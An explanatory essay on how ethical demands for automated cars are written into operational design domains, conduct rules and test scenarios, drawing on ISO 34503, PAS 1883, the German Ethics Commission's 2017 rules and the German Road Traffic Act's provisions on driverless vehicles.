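# Writing ethical constraints into operating domains, traffic rules and test scenarios

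## Operating domains, test scenarios and conduct rules

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for a sustained period. While it is on, it steers, brakes, monitors other traffic and chooses when to change lanes. A lane-keeping aid that relies on the driver to watch the road is not an ADS. Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the term ADS covers levels 3 to 5. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over, as long as the system stays within the conditions it was designed for. A level 5 system would have no such limits.

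Because levels 3 and 4 do have limits, somebody has to write them down. Somebody also has to write down how the car should behave inside them, and how anyone will check. Three kinds of document do this work. A domain description states where and when a system may operate. A conduct rule states what the system must, may or must not do in given circumstances. A test scenario describes a traffic situation to put the system through, and it needs a pass criterion, the rule for judging whether the system's behavior was acceptable. (Software testers call this a test oracle.)

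On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They do this through a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group had told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to minutes carried by GlobalAutoRegs. Much of what counts as acceptable driving will therefore be defined in documents that manufacturers write themselves.

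### A pedestrian crossing in the rain

In a hypothetical example, a car with an ADS is driving at 36 km/h on a town street in Britain, in light rain of about 2 mm an hour. A woman is standing at the curb by a zebra crossing ahead, which is a striped crossing without traffic lights.

The domain description for this car is its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of place, road, weather and traffic in which its makers designed it to function. Whoever writes an ODD picks entries from a taxonomy, an ordered tree of attributes such as road type or rainfall. Two such taxonomies are the British PAS 1883 and ISO 34503, which the International Organization for Standardization published as *Road Vehicles* (2023). The examples in ISO 34503 include a system that can handle only light rain, under 2.5 mm an hour, and a system with a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain.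 If our car had both limits, it would be only just inside its ODD.

If a car's operational design domain (ODD) allows only lighter rain, the car is outside it when rain reaches 4 mm an hour, whatever nearby pedestrians do. ISO 34503 requires the system to keep comparing current conditions with those in the ODD and to detect early enough to respond that it is nearing the boundary. The system can then hand over to a person, if there is one, continue in a reduced mode, or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip. The manufacturer decides where the boundary lies, and the standard acknowledges that no ODD will in practice cover everything that can happen on a real street. An ODD can list pedestrians among the road users the system can handle, but it does not address whether the car should stop for them.

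That belongs to the conduct rule. The British government's guidance, *Pedestrian cycle and equestrian crossings*, says drivers should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross and must give way once a pedestrian has moved onto the crossing. In Britain's Highway Code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice, so the driver's duty to this woman becomes a legal one when she steps off the curb. The Code, as reproduced in *Pedestrian crossings rules 191 to 199*, also tells drivers to give pedestrians plenty of time and not to harass them by revving the engine or edging forward. The rule against harassment asks for a kind of respect, separate from preventing injury. The same text tells drivers to allow more time for stopping on wet or icy roads. Rain thus appears in both documents, as a figure in millimeters in one and as "more time" in the other. A human driver judges from experience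 how much more time to allow, but a programmer has to specify a number.

Testers then check the car's behavior in scenarios. A scenario describes a traffic situation over time, including its setting, the other road users and what they do. It is a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of the street and everyone in it. The vocabulary standard ISO 34501, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), uses almost this street as its worked example. A car is traveling at a set speed when a pedestrian starts to cross, which triggers the scenario. The car is expected to slow to a stop and wait until the pedestrian has safely finished crossing. The pedestrian's arrival at the far side can trigger whatever comes next. To run this in a laboratory, testers add the remaining parts of a test case. ISO 34505, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), defines a test case as a set of inputs, steps, platforms (such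 as a simulator or a test track) and expected results, developed for a particular test objective.

A scenario's expected results include the pass criterion, and small changes to it let very different driving pass. If the criterion is "no contact with the pedestrian", a car that drives straight past the woman while she is still on the curb passes, and so does a car that brakes late and then creeps forward while she walks. If the criterion is "stops behind the give-way line and stays there until she has reached the other side", both cars fail. The first car ignored only a "should", so the stricter criterion turns advice into an obligation. The ISO example has the opposite gap, because it begins when the pedestrian starts to cross and so doesn't test how a car behaves toward someone who is waiting.

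The ODD also guides the choice of test scenarios. According to ISO 34503, testing should cover correct operation inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. For our street, the tests could be a run in steady drizzle, a run in which the rain rises above 2.5 mm an hour during the approach, and an attempt to switch the system on in a downpour, which the system should reject.

### Four levels of scenario detail

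Nobody can list every situation a car may meet, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, so test engineers describe families of situations and pick members from them. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of detail for these descriptions, to suit different stages of car development. Functional scenarios use plain language, for the experts who look for hazards at the start. Logical scenarios give ranges of measurable quantities in a formal notation, for the engineers who set technical requirements. Concrete scenarios give exact values, so that tests can be repeated.

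The abstract scenario, which sits between the functional and the logical level, came later. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) dates its first definition to 2021. The figures in the examples below are invented for the street above.

| Level | Form | The crossing at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language, usually without physical values | A car approaches a zebra crossing in light rain and a pedestrian steps out. |
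| Abstract | Formal statement of the relations that must hold | On any road with a zebra crossing, in any rain within the ODD, a pedestrian enters the crossing before the car reaches it. |
| Logical | Ranges for the parameters | Car at 20–40 km/h; rain at 0.5–2.5 mm/h; pedestrian steps out when the car is 15–50 m away. |
| Concrete | One fixed value for each parameter | Car at 36 km/h; rain at 2 mm/h; pedestrian steps out when the car is 30 m away. |

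The number of scenarios tends to grow as their descriptions become more concrete, according to FAME's *Concrete scenario* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary. A scenario described in one sentence of plain language can yield thousands of test runs.

In practice, the levels have not been clearly separated. The 2018 definition of a logical scenario allowed conditions that link the ranges, for example that one car must be slower than another. According to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners did not adopt these conditions, and the standard description language left them out. Ranges alone allow some combinations that make no sense. ASAM, the industry body that maintains the language, warns in *Scenario abstraction* that a logical scenario may combine speeds, distances and durations in ways that break the laws of physics. An abstract scenario avoids this by stating the relation between the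 values directly.

Ranges can hide moral choices as well, and the logical scenario in the table contains one. Assume the system takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² on the wet road. The distance it needs is its speed times the reaction time, plus the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

d = v·t + v² / 2a

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the car travels 5.6 m before it starts braking and another 12.3 m while braking, about 18 m in all. If the woman steps out when the car is 15 m away, it cannot stop before the crossing. At 30 km/h, it would need about 11 m and would stop about 4 m short of the crossing.

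The tester could trim this corner of the ranges, on the grounds that no car could have stopped, or keep it and fail the car for arriving at 40 km/h with someone standing at the curb. The Highway Code favors keeping it, since it asks drivers approaching a zebra crossing to look out for people waiting and to be ready to slow down or stop. But if the tester trims it, a later reader of the file would see only a range that starts at 20 m instead of 15 m.

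Converting a scenario from the functional to the abstract level also takes judgment, and ASAM acknowledges that the result often depends on the user's experience or subjective interpretation. A driver understands "a pedestrian is waiting to cross", but to make it machine-readable, someone must decide how close to the curb the pedestrian has to stand, which way they have to face and for how long. Each of these decisions changes which pedestrians the car will stop for.

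### The moral operational design domain

An ODD records what a system can handle. A group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers around Delft University of Technology has proposed a wider version, the moral operational design domain (moral ODD), which would also state where a system ought or ought not to operate, and for which moral reasons. Their aim was meaningful human control, the idea that people should stay morally responsible for an autonomous system even when nobody is operating it directly. The idea comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons. Calvert (2025) complains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that it still gives engineers too little explicit guidance.

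The group explains the difference between "can" and "ought" with a hammer. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but its morally acceptable use is to drive nails. Nobody needs this in writing, because it is common sense and the user is plainly responsible for any misuse. Responsibility is much less clear with an automated car or a program that screens job applicants, so the group wants the moral reasons spelled out. For driving, these might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving old people more independence. In hiring, an employer may want less discrimination or more applicants, while applicants care about having a say in how they present themselves. The group accepts that such reasons can conflict.

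Concern for the same people can support opposite conclusions about where an automated car should drive. If the car reliably detects pedestrians at a zebra crossing outside a care home, the ordinary operational design domain (ODD) includes that street. One could argue for leaving the street out of the moral ODD, since many residents walk slowly and may be frightened by a car with nobody at the wheel. One could equally argue for keeping it in, because the residents would gain most from a car they need not drive.

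The proposal requires designers to define the moral ODD explicitly and to build in a mechanism that keeps the system inside it. To define it, the group suggests modelling the environment and the relationships in it, then identifying the moral reasons at stake through case reviews, interviews and workshops with those affected. To keep the system inside it, the group borrows from automotive engineering and aviation. Geofencing keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, and flight envelope protection blocks commands that would take an aircraft beyond its limits. These methods work for limits on location and movement. The group offers much less for moral limits. It mentions probabilistic guarantees on a system's outcomes but doubts that they would hold up in real use.

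One of its members, the robotics researcher David Abbink, gives a more modest account in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023). In his example, a motorcyclist suddenly cuts across the path of a partly automated car on a motorway, and the human has to take over. A moral ODD drawn around such situations would settle what falls to the human and what to the machine. This is useful, but an ordinary ODD with a handover rule does nearly the same. The more demanding part of the proposal is deciding whether the system should be there at all.

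The group acknowledges that the boundaries of a moral ODD will stay blurred, because morally relevant things are hard to measure and people disagree about them. In its view, judging whether a system stays within those boundaries requires deliberation about the system, the people around it and its social and legal setting, rather than a yes-or-no check. The group wants humans to decide when a system may depart from the boundaries, and to be free to conclude that the system has no acceptable use in a given context.

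A moral operational design domain (ODD) whose boundaries require deliberation does not fit the existing formats. ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for every attribute in an ODD, and a test case ends in a pass or a fail. To use these formats, somebody would first have to replace the moral reason with something measurable, such as a street, an hour of the day or a speed.

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) goes some way toward making that replacement. Its value-aligned operational design domain contains a ranking of values to guide the system's decisions and the conditions under which the system must pass control to someone else. One sample rule would put the environment ahead of driving efficiency for more than half of the distance traveled. A computer can check this rule, but it is hard to believe that anyone's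 concern for the environment takes this form. The paper also leaves open how often a system may set a value aside before it counts as misaligned. Its method for finding out what people care about looks more promising. Rakow and colleagues model a car that passes cyclists legally but too close for comfort, show the situation to the people affected, and revise the model after hearing from them. This breaks discomfort down into things an engineer can work with, such as noise, obstruction or splash water.

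Being splashed would matter to the woman at the curb too, and a speed limit for puddles is easy to write. It is much less obvious how to write the rule against harassing her, or the reasons for and against driving past the care home. The German Ethics Commission's rules for automated driving contain many demands of both kinds, so they are good material for testing which ethical content can be written as domain descriptions, conduct rules and test scenarios, and what gets lost when it is.

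## The German Ethics Commission's rules and the 2021 road traffic law

In 2016 Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission "to develop the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". It first met that September and reported in June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge at the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other thirteen members included philosophers, lawyers and engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a former federal prosecutor, the heads of the national automobile club and the consumer federation, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission had no member from a pedestrian or cyclist association, although several of its rules are about pedestrians and cyclists.

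The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, published by the ministry (BMVI) in 2017, contains twenty rules, followed by the reasoning behind them. It concentrates on cars at levels 4 and 5. Many of the rules deal with liability, data ownership or driver training, but seven directly concern what a system does in traffic or how it is tested.

### Seven rules, sorted by logical form

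All seven are short paragraphs in the same solemn tone, but the work of turning them into a specification differs greatly from one to the next.

| Form | Rule | Demand | What a specification would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical target | 2 | Systems may get a license only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause. | Accident figures for a whole fleet and for comparable human driving |
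| Limit on place | 5 | Critical situations should not arise, if need be because the system stays out of traffic it cannot control. | A boundary |
| Ranking | 7 | If harm is unavoidable, human life comes before animals and property. | An ordered list of what can come to harm, and a forecast of the harm |
| Prohibition | 9 | No distinction by personal features, no offsetting of victims, no sacrifice of the uninvolved. | A definition of the forbidden choice |
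| Procedure | 18, 19 | Relevant scenarios go to a neutral body; in an emergency the car brings itself to a safe condition. | A trigger and the steps that follow it |
| Refusal to make a rule | 8 | Nobody can standardize a choice between one life and another. | Nothing, although the car will still do something |

The sorting is a little rough because some rules mix forms. Rule 5 also requires designers to make cars drive defensively, which is a conduct rule, and rule 9 includes a permission among its prohibitions.

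Rule 2 requires "a positive balance of risks" compared with human driving, which can only be assessed over many trips. Under rule 3, remaining risks are no objection as long as the balance is positive. The commission did not settle how much safer than people a system must be, or which methods would show it reliably. A positive balance can also leave some groups worse off. Suppose human drivers in some region kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians. The balance is positive because total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but 10 more pedestrians would die each year. Someone could object by citing the opening of rule 2, which puts the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations, but the opening gives no figure.

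Rule 5 gives pedestrians more protection. Designers should use every technical means to keep critical situations from arising, and their cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The means include better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people at risk, "intelligent" roads, and limiting a system to traffic environments it can control. This last measure gives a moral reason for leaving a street out of an ODD, but only on safety grounds, so it would not cover a street where a driverless car merely frightens people. The rule is also relevant to the tester who wanted to trim the range of distances at the zebra crossing, because a car that approaches too fast to stop for someone waiting there breaks rule 5 even before anyone steps out.

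Under rule 7, programmers must make the car accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission's reasoning adds that, once human injury is ruled out, protecting highly developed animals comes before avoiding simple, calculable property damage. The members knew that property damage can also injure people, as when a road tanker spills its load. They kept the ranking because it was plausible, engineers could already implement it, and it would prevent the most harm in most cases, while nobody could yet build a better rule. This is a fair defense, but it depends on the technology of 2017, because a car that could forecast the consequences of hitting a tanker would no longer need so simple a rule.

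In rule 8 the commission declined to go further because a choice between one human life and another depends on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behavior of the people in it. Its legal argument is that a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may find, looking back at the circumstances, that the driver was not culpable. A programmer would have to make that judgment in advance for every such case.

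The other part of the argument is about autonomy. A car is on a hillside road when it detects children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing the children, and either way he would be making a decision about his own death. If a programmer decides, someone else is making that decision for the passenger, even if the choice is ethically correct.

The car still has to do something in those two seconds. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, discusses nearly the same case in the Technical University of Munich's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. In his view, programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the only option is to brake as effectively as possible. That is a reasonable default, but it is also a rule, and on the hillside road it leaves the remaining risk with the children.

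The two procedures are easier to write down. Rule 19 requires the car to reach a "safe condition" in an emergency without human help. The commission called for a common definition of this condition but did not give one. Rule 18 is mostly about systems that keep learning while in service, which it allows only if they make traffic safer and meet the safety requirements. Its last sentence recommends sending relevant scenarios to a central catalog at a neutral body, which would develop general standards and perhaps acceptance tests. In the BMVI report's reasoning, manufacturers would submit the errors they identify, and the catalog would grow to include real hazardous situations. One idea was to collect cases in which a car misread its surroundings and the automated mode switched off.

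When the interviewer worries that manufacturers will choose different outcomes, Lütge proposes a catalog of scenarios and universally accepted standards, and suggests that the neutral body could also test cars before they go on sale. Such standards are sensible for most of the thousands of cases between the extremes, but for choices between lives they would bring back the standardization that rule 8 had rejected.

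### Fewer victims without offsetting lives

Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but its next sentence allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The two provisions look contradictory, and the commission put some effort into reconciling them.

The difficulty comes from a 2006 judgment on hijacked planes, in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would reduce them to instruments. The commission accepted the judgment as binding on lawmakers but noted that it is controversial. It cited Josef Isensee for the dispute in constitutional law and Niklas Luhmann for the one in ethics. Luhmann had asked whether modern society still has any norms it cannot give up.

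The commission gets around the judgment by considering the moment when the software is written. Programmers don't yet know who will be in an accident and can only forecast probabilities. A program that prefers property damage to injury, injury to death, and fewer victims to more could therefore be compatible with human dignity, provided it reduces the risk to every road user equally. Such a program would have been in the interest even of the people it later harms, at a time when nobody could have identified them. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers everyone's overall risk.

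The severity of the harm counts as well as the number of people harmed. In Lütge's example, a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several.

The condition of equal risk is much harder to meet than the vaccination comparison suggests. Suppose everyone in a town has a 10 in a million risk of dying on the road each year. A program that lowers this to 8 for everyone meets the condition. A second program that lowers it to 4 for people who usually travel in company and to 9 for people who cycle alone benefits everyone, but unequally. The vaccination argument would allow the second program because it only requires everyone to be better off, but the commission's wording seems to exclude it. A third program might cut total deaths but raise the risk for lone cyclists to 12, which both the argument and the wording rule out. A program that decides by the number of people at risk tends toward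 this result, because it always favors a group of three over someone cycling alone. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the commission's permission would therefore have to show risk figures for each kind of road user, not just a lower total.

The appeal to timing also has a problem. The aviation law was a general rule too, made before any of the passengers had boarded, and its supporters could have said that it lowered everyone's risk of dying in an attack. Lütge's answer is that the plane contains real people whom we can identify, whereas the programmers do not know their victims. But the car will also have a real person in front of its cameras when it steers. The remaining difference is that someone gives the order at that moment in the case of the plane, but not in the case of the car. Whether this is enough to separate the two cases depends on whether the wrong lies in the order or in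 the plan made beforehand.

The commission did not want to take the argument very far. It classifies any killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, as it would be if an airbag inflated improperly and killed someone. In both cases, the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to reduce the risk. No one, including the people in the car, has a duty to die for others, but the occupants may not save themselves by sacrificing someone uninvolved.

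The members could not agree on cases in which everyone the car might hit is already in its path. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it heads for four people on a crossing. Rule 9 forbids steering onto the sidewalk, where the car would kill a man who was in no danger. But if the car can only shift within its lane, it will hit either the three people on the left or the one on the right. The commission writes that if several lives are already under immediate threat, it would appear reasonable to demand the course that kills the fewest people. It then reports that the discussion had reached no satisfactory end and no full consensus, and asks for more research.

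The line between these two cases is awkward to program because who is "already threatened" depends on the car's predicted path, which the car recalculates many times a second. The word "uninvolved" is also difficult to apply. The man on the sidewalk clearly qualifies, but the rules do not settle whether the woman on the zebra crossing does, since she creates almost no risk for anyone yet is taking part in traffic.

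### The operating area in the Road Traffic Act

On August 23, 2017, the government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. A law on driverless cars followed in July 2021. The bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move such cars from testing into regular operation, at first in fixed areas. It added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act (StVG). The Act's current text is on the justice ministry's website as Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). An ordinance on permits and operation, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), contains the details.

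The limit on where a car may drive survived best. A driverless car may operate only in a fixed operating area, a part of the public road network that the car's keeper marks out on a digital map and the responsible authority approves. Unlike an ODD, this area is always a specific place. The ordinance connects this area to the ODD by requiring the authority to find that the car can, according to its operating permit, handle the driving task on those streets, and that the roads meet the permit's technical requirements.

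The authority also has to check that operation in the area would not endanger life and limb considerably beyond the general risk from ordinary local traffic. Rule 2 called for less harm than human drivers cause. The ordinance allows the same amount, and the word "considerably" (*erheblich*) seems to leave room for slightly more. The condition for the car's own permit is much stricter, since its operation must not endanger life or limb at all. No car could meet that condition if it were read literally, so in practice somebody at the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which issues the permit, has to decide how much danger is acceptable.

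A last condition is that approval must not conflict with other public interests. The ordinance gives protection from noise and air pollution as an example. This condition is the closest the German rules come to a moral ODD. An authority could perhaps use it to keep the street with the care home out of an approved area. The authority also has to consult the municipality concerned, and it can attach conditions, such as an initial ban on carrying passengers. The authority's files record the reasons for the approved area's boundary, but the car receives only the boundary.

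### The accident-avoidance clause

The commission's rules on unavoidable harm became three short items in section 1e of the Act. A driverless car must have a system for avoiding accidents that

- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of the different legal interests if it cannot avoid harming one or another, with human life as the highest priority;
- does no further weighting by personal features if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

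The second item keeps the top priority in rule 7's ranking but covers the rest only with the word "importance". The commission had ranked preventing any personal injury above protecting animals and property, and protecting animals above protecting ordinary property. Under the Act, a programmer has to infer that a pedestrian's broken leg matters more than a wrecked van. Few would disagree with that, but it is less obvious whether a dog matters more than the van.

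The ordinance turns the clause into a sequence of steps. The car must detect other road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects. It must then weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected and predict how everyone and everything will move, assuming that moving vehicles can brake at no more than 10 m/s². Finally, it must brake, swerve or respond in another way that fits the result. The braking figure is the only number in this passage, so the manufacturer has to work out how much property damage equals a minor injury, or what probability of a death outweighs an injury that is certain.

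The third item shortens rule 9. It omits the commission's list of age, gender and physical or mental constitution, and the Act does not define "personal features". Rule 9 covered every unavoidable accident, but the third item applies only when lives are in danger, so its wording does not cover a choice between breaking a child's arm and breaking an adult's.

Software may still detect age under a ban on weighting. German traffic rules require drivers to take special care near children and old people, and a driverless car has to follow the rules that apply to drivers. It also has to predict behavior, and a child at the curb is more likely than an adult to run into the road. The car may therefore need to recognize a child so that it can slow down, but it must disregard the child's age if a collision becomes unavoidable. An inspector would have to check where in the program the category for children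 has an effect, not just whether the category exists.

The biggest change is that the Act omits the ban on offsetting victims. Its rule against weighing personal features does not cover group size, because the number of people in a group is not a personal feature of anyone in it. Under the Act's wording, one manufacturer could build a car that always brakes in its lane, another could build one that steers toward the smaller group, and both could declare their cars compliant. The second could even cite the aim of reducing harm. Since the constitution stands above the Act, a court might read the ban back into it, but the court would then also have to decide whether the commission's argument about equal risk is sound.

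The clause also omits the ban on sacrificing the uninvolved. The ordinance's steps require the car to detect uninvolved third parties, among others, and weigh the risks to them, which is weaker protection than a prohibition. The Bundestag did not adopt rule 8's refusal either. The third item provides for choices between lives, and it excludes one consideration from the calculation without specifying what goes into it.

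### Stopping and asking a person

The 2021 law turned Rule 19's undefined safe condition into a defined one, the minimal risk condition. The car stops in the safest place possible and turns on its hazard lights, so as to give its occupants, other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety. It must do this if, for example, it reaches the edge of its operating area, develops a relevant fault or loses its radio link.

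The 2021 law goes beyond the commission's rules by also requiring the car to stop if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. If a delivery van is blocking the lane and the center line is solid, many human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go around. The driverless car must stop, propose a maneuver and send data about the situation to its technical supervisor. The supervisor is a person who does not watch the car constantly but can switch off its driving function and approve a maneuver. Before approving a maneuver, the supervisor must be able to judge the situation from the data and must find that the maneuver will not endanger traffic safety.

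If the supervisor prescribes a maneuver that would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, the car must not carry it out and must go to the minimal risk condition instead. After such a stop, the supervisor has to investigate the cause before letting the car drive on. If the stopped car is a danger to traffic, somebody has to remove it at once and investigate later.

The ordinance sets strict requirements for supervisors. They need a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, a driving license and a fairly clean driving record. People with three years' experience in the traffic or vehicle sector can help them. These requirements ensure that supervisors understand the machine, but do less to prepare them to decide for the car whether breaking a rule is justified in a particular situation.

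The procedure is a rather good way to write down an exception, because nobody has to list in advance all the circumstances in which a car may cross a solid line. But it only works when there is time for a person to decide. Rule 8 contrasted technical systems with a responsible driver who has the moral capacity to judge, and the Act provides such a person in the delivery van case. In the last two seconds before a collision, there is no time to consult that person, and the software has only the accident-avoidance clause to apply.

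### Who keeps the scenarios

Rule 18 called for a neutral catalog of test scenarios, but under the Gesetze im Internet text of the ordinance, the manufacturer draws up the catalog and submits it with the application for an operating permit. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can ask for more information and, when it monitors cars on the market, demand access to software and algorithms. The company being assessed still writes the first version of the catalog, however. Two manufacturers can also have different catalogs, which Lütge wanted to prevent.

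The law partly adopts the commission's aim of learning from failures. The keeper must store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and hand the data over if the authority needs them for its work. The authority may pass non-personal data to universities and other research bodies for accident research. To create a shared catalog, somebody would still have to turn the records into scenarios that every manufacturer must test. Sections 1d to 1l do not assign anyone that job or set up the accident investigation bureau that rule 8 suggested.

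### Changes in 2026

An amendment of May 12, 2026 allows a driverless car to have an EU type approval, or a comparable one, in place of the German operating permit. The government proposed this change in its draft, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). A car must meet all the conditions in section 1e, so one with an EU approval still needs an approved operating area and must still satisfy the accident-avoidance clause. For a German permit, the Federal Motor Transport Authority examines whether the car satisfies the clause before it goes into service. For a car with an EU approval, the amended section does not provide for a separate German check of the clause, though the manufacturer must still declare to the authority that the car complies.

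The authority can exempt test vehicles from section 1e, but a person on site must then monitor them constantly. Military, police, fire and rescue vehicles may depart from the technical requirements only as far as is strictly necessary for their official tasks.

The Act required the transport ministry to evaluate the 2021 rules after the end of 2023 and, if needed, again by 2030. It lists the development of autonomous driving, data protection and the lessons from test permits as topics, but not the accident-avoidance clause. The 2026 amendment changed only the ministry's name in this section of the Act.

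Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, wants more changes. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), it asks that companies as well as people be allowed to serve as technical supervisor. A company can bear liability better than an employee can, but a person would still have to look at the data and decide whether the vehicle may cross the solid line, and the law would need to account for that person's role. Bitkom also wants a simpler procedure for adding neighboring streets to an operating area if the type of service and the safety concept stay the same. For most streets this would save a lot of paperwork without any loss. But a new street might have a care home on it, and the simpler procedure would still apply if the service and safety concept were unchanged.

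## What an operational design domain taxonomy can say

A German operating area is a shape on a map. An operational design domain (ODD) can include such a shape, but it can also exclude heavy rain, cobblestones or cyclists, and make one condition depend on another. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from Britain, where BSI, the national standards body, published the specification PAS 1883 in August 2020 to fill an urgent gap for industry. Its technical author was Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick. The tree of attributes in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) was adopted, with changes, in ISO 34503 three years later. The ISO standard also includes requirements for how to write an ODD definition.

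BSI released a new edition of PAS 1883, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide*, on March 13, 2025. It is a guide to the ISO standard that succeeded the earlier edition. It drops the content that the ISO standard had replaced, explains the grammar at more length, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

The 2020 text and the ISO standard differ on who writes an ODD. In 2020 the task fell to "stakeholders", alone or in consultation, and Khastgir's examples included local authorities and regulators as well as manufacturers. ISO 34503 requires the developer to write the ODD and only recommends comparing it with other people's requirements before deployment. A city council can still write its own ODD when it buys a transport service, but a school that the cars drive past has no equivalent way to set requirements.

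The newest piece is OpenODD 1.0.0, a file format that ASAM (2025) released on April 3, 2025. It is still the current version. Engineers can use it to write an ODD as a spreadsheet or as structured text, and to convert between the two. Software can then compare the ODD with test scenarios or with the conditions around a car. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that a Volkswagen manager described, at an ASAM seminar in 2026, how the group's American robotaxi business is implementing the format.

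### Entries with moral weight

PAS 1883:2020 has three branches. Scenery covers fixed features such as roads, lane markings, junctions and zones. Environmental conditions cover weather, dust, light, and radio and satellite connections. Dynamic elements cover the traffic and the vehicle itself. The taxonomy lists five kinds of roundabout, thirteen optional wind strengths and volcanic ash. It has an entry for school zones but none for children.

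A few entries matter morally as well as technically:

| Entry | Place in the tree | What including it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| School zone | Scenery, with other zones | The car can drive there | Whether children are arriving at the time |
| Shared space | Scenery, with road types | The car can drive among people on foot and on bicycles | Who gives way |
| Pedestrian crossing | Scenery, with bridges and toll plazas | The car can handle a street that has one | Whether it stops for someone waiting |
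| Vulnerable road users | Dynamic elements | The car can drive near them | How fast and how close it may pass |
| Animals | Dynamic elements | The car can drive where they may appear | Which animals, and what the car may risk to spare them |

The definition of a vulnerable road user changed between the two standards. Khastgir defined one as anybody more easily injured than a typical person in a car, lorry or bus, and mentioned people on mobility scooters. The ISO definition is based on a lack of protection and also includes people with disabilities or reduced mobility and orientation. This is an improvement because it explicitly covers someone like a confused old man on the pavement outside a care home. A manufacturer that lists vulnerable road users has therefore claimed that its car can cope with him.

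The German commission wanted highly developed animals to take priority over ordinary property, which requires a car to tell a dog from a pigeon. PAS 1883:2020 has only one word for all animals. Finer categories would be hard to agree on. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) gives the example of a dog, which could count as a small animal, a medium-sized animal, a domestic animal or an animal common on Swedish roads.

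Khastgir's text also contains a real ODD, for a trial on the paths of Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. One line reads "we allow [vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorized agents]". This means that the vehicle may operate around them because its makers think it can, though the wording sounds as if the operators were letting people into the park. The line doesn't cover the separate question of whether people in the park wanted a driverless vehicle on their paths.

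### "We allow" and "we do not allow"

An ODD can be a checklist with "yes" or "no" beside each attribute. Checklists are easy to fill in, but they cannot easily link one attribute to another, so Khastgir also offers a version in short sentences. Each sentence names an attribute and allows or disallows certain values. One example allows motorways, excludes minor roads, and adds an exception that rules out motorways in rain. ISO 34503 keeps these operations as inclusion, exclusion and conditional statements. It also allows limits on duration, so an ODD could include heavy rain for up to two minutes.

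No author can list everything, so an ODD also needs a rule for whatever it leaves unmentioned. Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation center, distinguishes two modes. In a restrictive ODD, anything the author has not listed is outside. In a permissive ODD, the author lists only what is excluded, and everything else in the taxonomy is inside. (The names are easy to mix up, and the paper itself swaps them in one sentence.)

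A car might come up behind a mobility scooter on the road when its ODD does not mention mobility scooters. If the taxonomy has an entry for them, the car is outside a restrictive ODD and inside a permissive one. If the taxonomy has no such entry, the car is still outside a restrictive ODD, but nobody can tell whether it is inside a permissive one. The restrictive mode seems the better default for anything that could hurt people, because a permissive ODD can include situations that nobody designed the car to handle.

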